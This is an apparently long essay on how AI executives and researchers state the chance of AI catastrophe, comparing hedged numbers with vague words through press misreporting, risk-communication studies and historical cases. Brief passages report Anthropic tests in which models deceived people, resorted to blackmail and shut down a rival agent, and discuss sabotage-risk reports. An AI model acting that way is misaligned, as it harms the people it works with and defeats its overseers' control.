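An executive's estimate is usually more useful before he adjusts it for other people's views. It may reflect test results and internal discussions that outsiders haven't seen, whereas anyone can look up the views of Hinton and LeCun or the survey results and adjust for them. But to predict what he will do, people need the figure he acts on, and only he can say whether that is the adjusted or the unadjusted one.

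The adjustment can be very large. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author assigned probabilities to 11 claims and arrived at an "inside view" of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to the author, who cut it to 3.38% to allow for various biases. A year later, the author decided that this method of adjustment had been completely wrong.

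An executive has more opportunity than most people to lower his estimate in deference to others for the wrong reasons, and he can do it without lying. Respectable people disagree so widely about AI that he can reach almost any figure by choosing whom to defer to. He will arrive at a much lower number if he gives most weight to Huang and LeCun than if he gives it to Hinton. Listeners could see how much deference had changed his estimate if he gave them both figures, for example "my own reading is 40%, but I'd say 15% after allowing for people I respect who disagree", and named those people.

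## How a published number can mislead

An executive's estimate can be sincere and still mislead the public. After Hubinger's post in September 2026, several writers argued that people in the AI industry mislead the public in this way whenever they publish such figures. Some of these writers oppose giving any percentage, even a carefully qualified one.

### A hunch with a percent sign

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. Gold, a software engineer in San Francisco, thinks most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he points to the lack of past cases, whereas epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study when Covid began. He accepts that technical people can use personal probabilities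 to compare and update their beliefs, but he calls it "wildly irresponsible" to publish one this alarming with no evidence behind it. He wants technical people to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number. Gold was seconding Bryan Cantrill, a founder of the computer maker Oxide, who had argued in a blog post the day before that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear like this.

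In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She says it has only the speaker's reputation behind it, though it looks like a forecast of rain or the odds of dying in a plane crash. She doesn't think averaging people's estimates helps, since it turns many baseless numbers into one.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people take a more precise estimate as a sign of a more confident speaker. This gives some support to Hassabis's worry that a number implies more precise knowledge than the speaker has, though it is a better argument against saying "11.3%" than against saying "somewhere around 10%".

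Gold goes too far when he says the number has no evidence behind it. Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes Anthropic experiments in which models deceived people in stress tests and resorted to blackmail in simulated settings. Those results bear on whether AI will stay under control, but nobody can tell from them whether the risk is 10% or 1%. The point about expertise also applies to people who reassure the public. If nobody is an expert on AI extinction, the head of OpenAI isn't one either, and many people will take his "very low" for an expert opinion too.

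Tim Harford has a different worry, which would remain even if the numbers were good. He retells a story about strategic planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Harford asks whether swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start the serious conversations about AI or a good way to avoid them.

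A published estimate could either start a conversation about the risk or help people avoid one. If an executive says 25% and the interviewer moves on to the next topic, they have avoided it. She could start it by asking which disasters he has in mind and what would lower the figure.

### What became of "more than 10%"

Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported both statements accurately, but other people changed the date, the number, the conditions or the speaker when repeating them.

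The date was the detail most often misreported. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's "within the next decade", but the summary above it says "this decade" and credits the estimate to Anthropic "researchers" in general. Shendruk, who was writing to warn people about this number, quotes the post word for word but a few paragraphs later describes it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030".

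The change of date makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years. Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is the same every year, since his concern is superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But people who read "by 2030" will have thought he was predicting a risk about twice as high.

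*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), published on the local news site SFist, dropped the "more than" from Hubinger's estimate and put the risk at 10% "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's estimate had no such condition. Adding one makes the claim milder than his, because his figure presumably allows for the chance that safeguards turn out to be good. If he thought there was an even chance of good safeguards, and no risk with them, an overall risk of 10% would mean a 20% risk without them.

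Hubinger's personal estimate was also reported as Anthropic's. In a PBS broadcast available online from TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, a journalist summarized Anthropic's message as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" of extinction within a decade. Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" for the odds, so the two were easy to confuse. Financial Express explained that Anthropic hadn't officially assigned any such probability.

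It is harder to untangle who said what. On 10 September a small news site published *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026). The headline attaches Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and to a date close to Coxon's, although the article correctly credits Hubinger and says "within the next decade". Coxon had put no odds on extinction in his resignation post. But the next day, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), he said on a TMZ show that there was a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check. When the Canadian newspaper L'Express later credited Coxon with 10% within ten years, it had the figure right but left out his condition. TMZ itself presented his answer as "how much time we have left", although he had given the probability of extinction within a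 period, not the time remaining until it.

Hubinger could have prevented some of this by writing more in the first place. For example, he might have written:

> I think there's at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036, allowing for the safety work I expect. This is my own judgment, not a calculation or Anthropic's position. I'm worried about future superintelligence, and I think the risk from today's models is low.

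Giving a calendar year would have stopped people from confusing "the next decade" with "this decade". Stating what he assumed about safety work would have left less room for SFist's condition. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that he described the risk from current models as low in a follow-up post, but by then many people had seen only the first post. Readers who missed the follow-up could easily have thought he was contradicting Anthropic, which had published an assessment in August describing the risks from its models as low.

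No wording would have stopped a headline writer from attributing Hubinger's number to Coxon, or calmed every reader. Newport quotes Hubinger's entire first post under a headline that accuses Anthropic of having "threatened to kill billions of people". But readers can be alarmed without misunderstanding the number. Someone who knows that 10% is one informed person's guess, and somewhat trusts that person's judgment, has good reason to be alarmed.

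### From "really, really badly" to extinction

Amodei's figures have been misreported in a similar way, but more of the confusion began with him. In October 2023, the month he gave his range of 10% to 25%, The Blaze ran a headline about Google's investment in a company whose chief executive admits to "a one in four chance of destroying humanity". The headline used only the top of his range and replaced his outcome with a worse one. The article gave the whole range, citing the Daily Mail, but still described it as the chance of destroying humanity.

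Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" was even easier to misread, because accounts differ on what he was asked. According to Axios, VandeHei asked for his p(doom), but according to a social media post about the same exchange, which both TechRadar and Windows Central embedded, VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Windows Central then wrote of a 25% chance "of AI dooming us all".

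TechRadar compared Amodei's 25% estimate to a one-in-four chance that a car will explode every time the driver turns the key. A driver who started that car ten times would have about a 6% chance of surviving. Amodei's estimate was a single probability for the future as a whole, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the risk he described.

Shendruk's list of p(doom) estimates has the same fault. She defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction but gives Amodei's as 10–25%, which is his range for a broader outcome. Her table lists Altman's as ">0%" because he won't name a percentage.

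Amodei could have prevented most of these errors by adding one sentence to explain what he meant by "badly". He now avoids giving a single figure. DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?* quotes him telling CNN that "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice.

### What a range does to trust

Executives may fear that people will stop believing them if they give a wide range with a figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, with 5,780 participants in total. One was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another was a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range around it or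 a statement that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed in words or in numbers. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Saying only "this could be wrong" seems to reduce trust in a speaker more than saying "between 5% and 30%", perhaps because people have to guess how wrong the figure could be.

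Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same during the pandemic. In an international experiment with 10,519 people, adding a numerical range to a Covid statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. Further studies found an equally small effect for estimates of future Covid figures and for economic and environmental statistics.

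These were mostly measurable quantities, which limits how much an executive can learn from them. A range around an unemployment figure indicates how far a survey may have missed the true number, whereas a range around a p(doom) describes the opinion of one person, who may be about to sell shares. The p(doom) range will also be much wider in proportion. Kerr's result for future figures helps a little, but epidemiologists had models and earlier waves to work from.

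*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested advice that was closer to a personal forecast. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They preferred advisers who sounded confident, but they didn't judge advisers more harshly for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. So an executive can probably say firmly that his estimate is 5% to 30% without being judged worse for it, and apologising for the estimate may hurt him more than giving it.

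Johnson and Slovic (1995), in *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, found less encouraging results. In three studies of 180 to 272 people, they showed residents of Eugene, Oregon, mock news stories about environmental hazards. In some of the stories, an agency gave a range for the risk. Discussing the uncertainty seemed to make the agency look honest to some readers and incompetent to others. These studies are old and rather small, and they covered only small health risks from pollution, but they are more relevant than the large studies about unemployment because they tested estimates of risk.

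These findings are better news for executives than for their critics. An executive who admits uncertainty wants people to go on trusting him, and the experiments suggest that they mostly will. Gold and Shendruk think people already trust these numbers far too much. If giving a range barely lowers that trust, it may not remove much of the borrowed authority either. Participants did understand from the range that the figure was uncertain, but the experiments didn't test whether readers would still remember the range a week later or include it when they told a friend.

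### A reactor study with the wrong margins

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, the best-known official attempt to estimate the probability of a technological disaster that had not yet happened. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team had no record of meltdowns in commercial reactors to count, so they broke accidents into chains of failures (a pipe breaks, a pump fails to start, an operator makes a mistake) and combined the probabilities of the steps. They estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

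Most people who read any of it read the executive summary, which compared nuclear accidents with other disasters. The summary estimated that 100 running reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 or more people, the same chance as for a meteorite. That comparison left out deaths from cancer years later.

According to the notes on the study's charts, its probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five. But in 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Commission that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The group also thought the executive summary described the report poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

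In January 1979 the Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable. The Commission did not give up on the method, and Lewis's group wanted it used more because they thought it had made the study of reactor safety more rational. Rasmussen's team had found, for instance, that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Two months after the Commission's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

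Giving a range does not always cure false precision. Rasmussen's team gave one, and it was too narrow. An executive's "10% to 25%" could be just as overconfident as a flat 15%. But this example also weakens the case for having no numbers. Because the team had published its steps, outsiders could find out what was wrong with the total and keep what was useful, which nobody can do with a p(doom) that comes without reasons.

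### President Obama's coin toss

Before the 2011 raid in Abbottabad, President Obama heard estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, ranging from 30% or 40% to 95%. Kay and King consider these estimates of little use to him. According to Mark Bowden's book *The Finish* (2012), Obama cut the discussion short by calling the odds fifty-fifty. He later complained that he was getting probabilities that "disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) studies the episode.

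Friedman and Zeckhauser blame how the officials and the President handled the numbers. They argue that a decision-maker can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single one. Suppose Obama thought 40% and 80% were equally likely to be the right figure. In 100 such situations, bin Laden would be in the compound in 20 of the 50 where 40% was right and 40 of the 50 where 80% was right. That is 60 in 100, so for a decision Obama had to make that day, he should have treated the chance as 60%. (Philosophers who defend imprecise credences would deny that he could always weight the figures like this.) By the same reasoning, fifty-fifty was probably too low, because Bowden reports that most of the officials put the chance at around 80%.

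Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the spread matters when a decision can wait. They want analysts to report, as "confidence", how resilient each estimate is to new information, so that a president can judge whether another month of surveillance is worth the delay.

Obama also needed to know why his advisers disagreed. In Bowden's account, Michael Morell, the deputy director of the CIA, whose own estimate was 60%, told him that they all had the same information. He said those who had spent recent years successfully hunting al-Qaeda were confident in their judgment, while those who had lived through the agency's mistake about Iraqi weapons were not. The gap between 40% and 95% therefore seems to reflect different experiences rather than a dispute over facts. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun would probably also be easier to understand if each explained which past experience he was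 relying on.

Bin Laden was in the compound, but that one outcome doesn't show that the official who said 95% was the best judge.

### A warning with no number in it

Coxon's resignation post is a rough test of Gold's advice to warn people without giving odds, since it contained no percentage. Within a day, Axios described an "online panic". Hubinger's reply, which included a 10% estimate, added to the panic, so nobody can say how much Coxon's post would have caused alone. But leaving out a number didn't protect Coxon from being misquoted. People wanted to know how likely it was that AI would kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and Chen's headline attributed an answer to him that he hadn't given.

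The third premise of the argument from uncertainty, that an executive who publishes a personal probability misleads the public, is true of many bare percentages. Most of these errors came from something the speaker left out, such as the year, the outcome or the reasons. The exception is that a percent sign makes a guess seem more authoritative. A speaker can reduce this effect by giving a wide range and explaining where it came from, but some people will still treat the estimate as a measurement. An executive who worries about those people still has to compare them with the ones he would mislead by saying "very low" or by not answering. Refusing to answer also leaves the numbers already in circulation uncorrected.

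## Whether vague words hide more than a hedged number

Lila Ibrahim's answer, "It's not zero", is consistent with a 0.001%, 1% or 25% chance that AI kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths at those probabilities is 80,000, 80 million and two billion respectively. An expected number is an average over possible futures, and in each of these futures either everyone dies or no one does.

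An executive who says "between 2% and 30%" reveals more than one who says "very low", even though the top of his range is fifteen times the bottom. He has excluded 72 of the 100 percentage points on the scale. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't run a risk above 1% now knows that he puts the risk above that limit. If her limit is 10%, his range doesn't settle whether he puts the risk above it, but she can at least see that, which she couldn't from "very low".

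Executives say vague words are more modest than a number, which would overstate what they know. American intelligence analysts also chose vague words over numbers for decades, and one of them examined the problems this had caused.

### A serious possibility

In March 1951, analysts warned the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that worked on the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the board. One member had been thinking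 of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the others fell in between.

The second discovery probably troubled Kent more than the first. A reader can misunderstand any phrase, but the board members had worked on this sentence together and believed they agreed on its meaning. They learned otherwise only because an outsider asked for the odds.

Ten years later, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade their homeland at the Bay of Pigs. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the chiefs privately put the chance of toppling Fidel Castro at about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". David Gray, the general who wrote the report, said they had expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy found it encouraging. In 1977 Gray was still troubled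 that he hadn't insisted on figures. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have called off the invasion if he had read "30%", but he would have known what his advisers thought.

Kent tried to make vague words clearer by tying a few phrases to numbers. He began with eleven grades of likelihood but dropped them because the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. His second chart had five grades, and the lowest, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take about five points. That range may be precise enough for many questions about foreign armies, but 2% and 12% chances of human extinction differ by 800 million expected deaths.

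Kent also allowed for cases in which an analyst can't give any odds. If the evidence shows only that something important is neither certain nor impossible, the analyst should call it "possible", so that officials know to make contingency plans. This is probably the best defence of Ibrahim's "not zero". It doesn't cover Demis Hassabis's "probably non-negligible", because Kent forbade adding words such as "serious" or "distinct" to "possible". He thought people who did this were hinting at odds they couldn't support, and he called it fudging.

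Even the bare word "possible" can mislead, because in ordinary speech people also use it for something with a low probability. Kent's colleague David Wark surveyed how people in the intelligence business understood such terms and, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about the other terms. Kent conceded to the colleagues who resisted his chart that many readers take in only the general feel of a sentence, however carefully the writer has chosen the words.

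### What readers make of defined words

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, went further than Kent managed to and published its definitions. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues had 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probabilities they thought the writers meant. Their answers were often well outside the official ranges, even when the readers had the definitions in front of them, and varied with their own beliefs about climate change.

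Budescu and others repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. People everywhere took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

Words for small risks can mislead people even more. In a 2004 study, Peter Knapp and colleagues told some patients taking a cholesterol drug that one of its side effects, inflammation of the pancreas, was "rare". On average, those patients put their chance of getting it at 18%. Others were told the actual frequency, 0.04%, and put their chance at about 2%. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the average estimate was roughly nine times as high among patients who were given the word.

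Sam Altman may therefore be frightening people by calling the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low". If he privately thinks they are one in a thousand, he would probably reassure more people by saying so. Journalists also replace one vague phrase with another. TMZ got the answer from him and opened its story by reporting that AI "probably won't kill us all", a phrase that would fairly describe a 40% risk.

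Phrases also differ in which outcome they emphasise. In 1999, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed that people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" it would help than when it was "quite uncertain" that it would, though they took both phrases to mean about the same probability. Similarly, Hassabis's "definitely non-zero" makes people think about the catastrophe and Altman's "very low" makes them think about its absence, so the two men sound as if they disagree even though both could have 3% in mind.

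### The cost of rounding

Apart from the risk of misunderstanding, using words instead of numbers might lose very little information if forecasters can't make fine distinctions anyway. Friedman and colleagues tested whether they can, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

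The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score. They then sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and scored them again. For example, someone who gives an event a 2% chance has a squared error of 0.02², or 0.0004, if it doesn't happen. If her forecast goes into a 0% to 14% category, it becomes 7%, and the error rises to 0.0049.

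| Categories | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two (as in "we judge that it will") | 31% | 562% |
| Three (low, medium or high confidence) | 12% | 236% |
| Seven of equal size | 2% | 40% |
| Seven, as US intelligence guidelines define them | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their errors were so small that even a slight increase multiplied them. For most people, seven categories were nearly as good as exact percentages. But Friedman and colleagues measured only what is lost when the reader knows exactly which category a word stands for. An executive who says "very low" hasn't defined any categories, so the losses that Kent and Budescu found are added to that one.

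The results for the lowest category, from 0% to 14%, matter most because many estimates of AI catastrophe fall within it. Rounding raised the superforecasters' error in that category by 86% on average. Across all forecasters, it raised error by about 3% on average but slightly improved accuracy on the typical question. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding also improved their average. So if an ordinary forecaster gives one event 1% and another 10%, the difference may mean very little. This supports executives who think a single figure would be false precision, but "somewhere under 14%" would still be far more informative than "not zero".

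None of this has been shown to hold for long-range forecasts. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how precision affects accuracy over several years. The pattern was much the same for the tournament's shorter and longer forecasts, but even the longer ones covered months rather than decades. The study is evidence against the claim that numbers are arbitrary whenever the subject is as complicated as world politics, but it can't show that "12%" is a better answer about extinction than "5% to 20%".

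Precision also depended on things people can learn. The forecasters who lost most from rounding were no better educated or more numerate than others of similar accuracy. They had answered more questions, and forecasters with an hour's training in probability did better than those without it. So Altman, who joked that his statistics weren't good enough, could probably improve with practice, at least on questions whose answers he can check.

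People who do give numbers usually round them. About half of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, finds clear evidence that professional economic forecasters round their probabilities too. So a listener can usually take "10%" to mean "around 10%".

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether exact odds bias the people who use them. In their survey experiments, national security professionals who received numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. But professionals who had to produce numbers became more overconfident, especially those whose judgment was already poor. If the same is true of AI, publishing a figure may harm the executive's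 own judgment more than the public's.

### Words that are hard to hold against anyone

In 1990 the psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen described a "preference paradox" in which people tend to prefer numbers when someone else gives the odds, but words when they give the odds themselves. People with nothing to hide show this preference, so an executive's use of words instead of numbers isn't evidence of bad faith. Words may feel closer to what he believes.

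Vague words also make it easier for an executive to fool himself. David Piercey, an accounting researcher, published experiments in 2009 in which people with a motive to reach a particular conclusion slanted their assessments further toward it when they used words than when they used numbers. A vague word can fit a convenient answer, but someone who writes down 5% has to believe it, or at least be able to defend it. An executive whose company depends on the risk being acceptable has a strong motive of this kind.

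Forecasts made in words are also hard to check. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that researchers generally need numerical probabilities to measure accuracy, but that most published forecasts use vague expressions instead. Nobody can score a single forecast of extinction, but people can notice when a number changes. If an executive says 1% one year and 8% the next, a journalist will ask him why, but he could call both estimates "very low" and hide the change.

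Vague words may protect a speaker's reputation less than he expects. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark studied how people judged a communicator when an event he had described as improbable happened anyway. People thought him more credible, and less mistaken, if he had given a number than if he had said the event was "unlikely". People also mostly keep trusting speakers who give a range, so the fear of looking ignorant is a poor reason to avoid giving one.

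### A manager who could not quantify

At the start of the Apollo programme, engineers at General Electric reportedly calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back was below 5%. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989 that NASA's head thought such numbers could do irreparable harm and stopped the work. According to a later NASA guide to risk assessment, an unacceptably low early estimate led the agency to avoid numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, its engineers relied mainly on listing how each part could fail and what would follow.

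The early estimate looks far too pessimistic. Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and no astronaut died in flight, although three had died in a fire during a launch-pad test. NASA's leaders could fairly say that publishing the figure might have ended the programme for a bad reason. But when they gave up the method, they also lost a way to find out which failures were most likely.

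In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out in an appendix to the commission's report that, on the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

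The managers' number was absurd, so giving a number doesn't guarantee good sense. But Feynman could show that it was absurd with one line of arithmetic, which he couldn't have done with "very safe".

Feynman had to press a manager for a number. In his 1988 memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, he recalls asking three engineers and the manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that a main engine failure would keep a shuttle flight from being completed. Two of the engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third was 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and that people judged reliability from experience, quality control and engineering judgment. Feynman objected that this explained how Lovingood had become confident, but not how confident he was. Lovingood then said he was 100% confident, corrected himself to slightly less, and finally put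 the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000.

Lovingood had a definite belief all along. The engineers in the room thought it was badly wrong, but they could hardly have argued with it if he had stopped at "cannot quantify". His example shows that a person can sincerely decline to quantify a risk and then produce a figure after two more questions, though it doesn't show that Hassabis or Ibrahim has a number in mind.

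### Climate scenarios without odds

In 2000 the UN climate panel published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. Its 2001 report used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that planners would need likelihoods and would make up their own if the experts didn't supply them.

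Readers can draw different probabilities from the same range. Suppose a city wants to know the chance of warming above 5°C. If its planners treat every temperature in the panel's range as equally likely, they get 18%. If they assume that the middle of the range is most likely and the probability falls steadily to zero at either end, they get about 7%. The range gives no reason to prefer either assumption, and the planners may not notice that they have made one.

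Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and that nobody can repeat the next century. Future emissions depend on choices about population, technology and politics that people haven't yet made. They said experts who attached odds to those emissions would offer spurious opinion and hide how uncertain the future was. Hassabis's objection to a p(doom) number is very similar.

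Schneider was right about the users. Within months, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and published a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. The problem returned with a later set of scenarios. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that people were presenting the worst case as "business as usual", the expected result of doing nothing.

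This doesn't refute Grübler and Nakicenovic, because the experts' probabilities might have been spurious too. But people were going to use some set of probabilities, and the people who wrote the scenarios were better placed than most to say which were plausible. They could also have given several sets and explained why they didn't fully trust any of them. The same applies to an executive who says only "not zero", because listeners will supply the odds themselves, perhaps from films or the last headline they saw.

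### One sentence with many meanings

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories. The introduction to *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and that a short statement could open up the discussion.

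The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but within days he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, should be taken seriously without panicking. He called that "a really low bar" and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), another signatory, the computer scientist Scott Niekum, described a wider set of dangers, from near-term effects on minority groups to catastrophes further off.

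Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would take a major scientific advance, and Schneier agreed. They had to guess because someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could have signed the statement as readily as someone who put it at 50%. Even the organisers' press release changed the meaning slightly. The statement was only about how much priority the risk of extinction from AI should have, but the headline put that risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about its size.

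A number would have kept many people from signing. If the statement had put the risk at 1% or more, Schneier would have noticed and presumably refused, and so might some of the executives. The organisers wanted to show that worrying about extinction was respectable, and a vague sentence with hundreds of eminent signatories did that better than a precise one with twenty. But the statement is weak evidence of how worried Altman or Hassabis was in 2023. The organisers could have found out by asking each signatory for a range and publishing the results without names.

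### From "very low" to "low"

Companies also use words to rate the risk from their own models, in documents far more careful than an interview. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 would act on goals nobody intended and so help cause a catastrophe. They judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same phrase in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. In summer 2026, it published two system cards, the reports that accompany its models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic kept "very low" but said the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its rating for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

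The Japanese news site ITmedia reports in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* that Anthropic raised the rating for its most advanced models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In controlled tests where several AI agents competed, one model had shut down a rival agent. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
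| October 2025 | Models in use by summer 2025 | Very low, not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |

Readers can tell from these ratings that the risk rose, but not by how much. Suppose "very low" covered everything below 1%. The risk could then have grown ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, and kept the same label, while a further rise to 1.1% would have changed it. Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models help by showing a trend that the label alone would have hidden.

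Explaining one vague phrase with another doesn't help much. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the first of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic used "very low but not negligible" to mean that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to a catastrophe. That doesn't tell readers how large a risk must be to count as significant.

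Verbal estimates are also hard to combine. The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, widespread and undetected form of misalignment. It gives four lines of evidence, two supporting the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and that each figure is what a person would believe if she started at 50% and saw only that line of evidence. If the four lines are independent, together they would lower her estimate to about 2%. If they all rest on the same few observations, it might stay near 20%. Numbers would make it easier for a critic to notice this difference and ask which figure the company had in mind.

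METR has also reviewed parts of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi's summary is that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low. This outside check is valuable, but Kent's board also agreed on "serious possibility," and an outsider can't tell from the shared word "low" whether METR and Anthropic have similar odds in mind.

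In September, CBS News reported an estimate of more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, who had been an internal reviewer of Anthropic's pilot report. His figure concerned future superintelligence, so it doesn't contradict the company's "low" rating of particular models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the August report covers only three kinds of threat, which isn't a complete list. But the two statements are hard to compare because one is a number and the other a word. "Low" could mean 0.1%, in which case Hubinger expects much more danger from future models than from present ones, or it could mean 5%, in which case the present models are already alarming.

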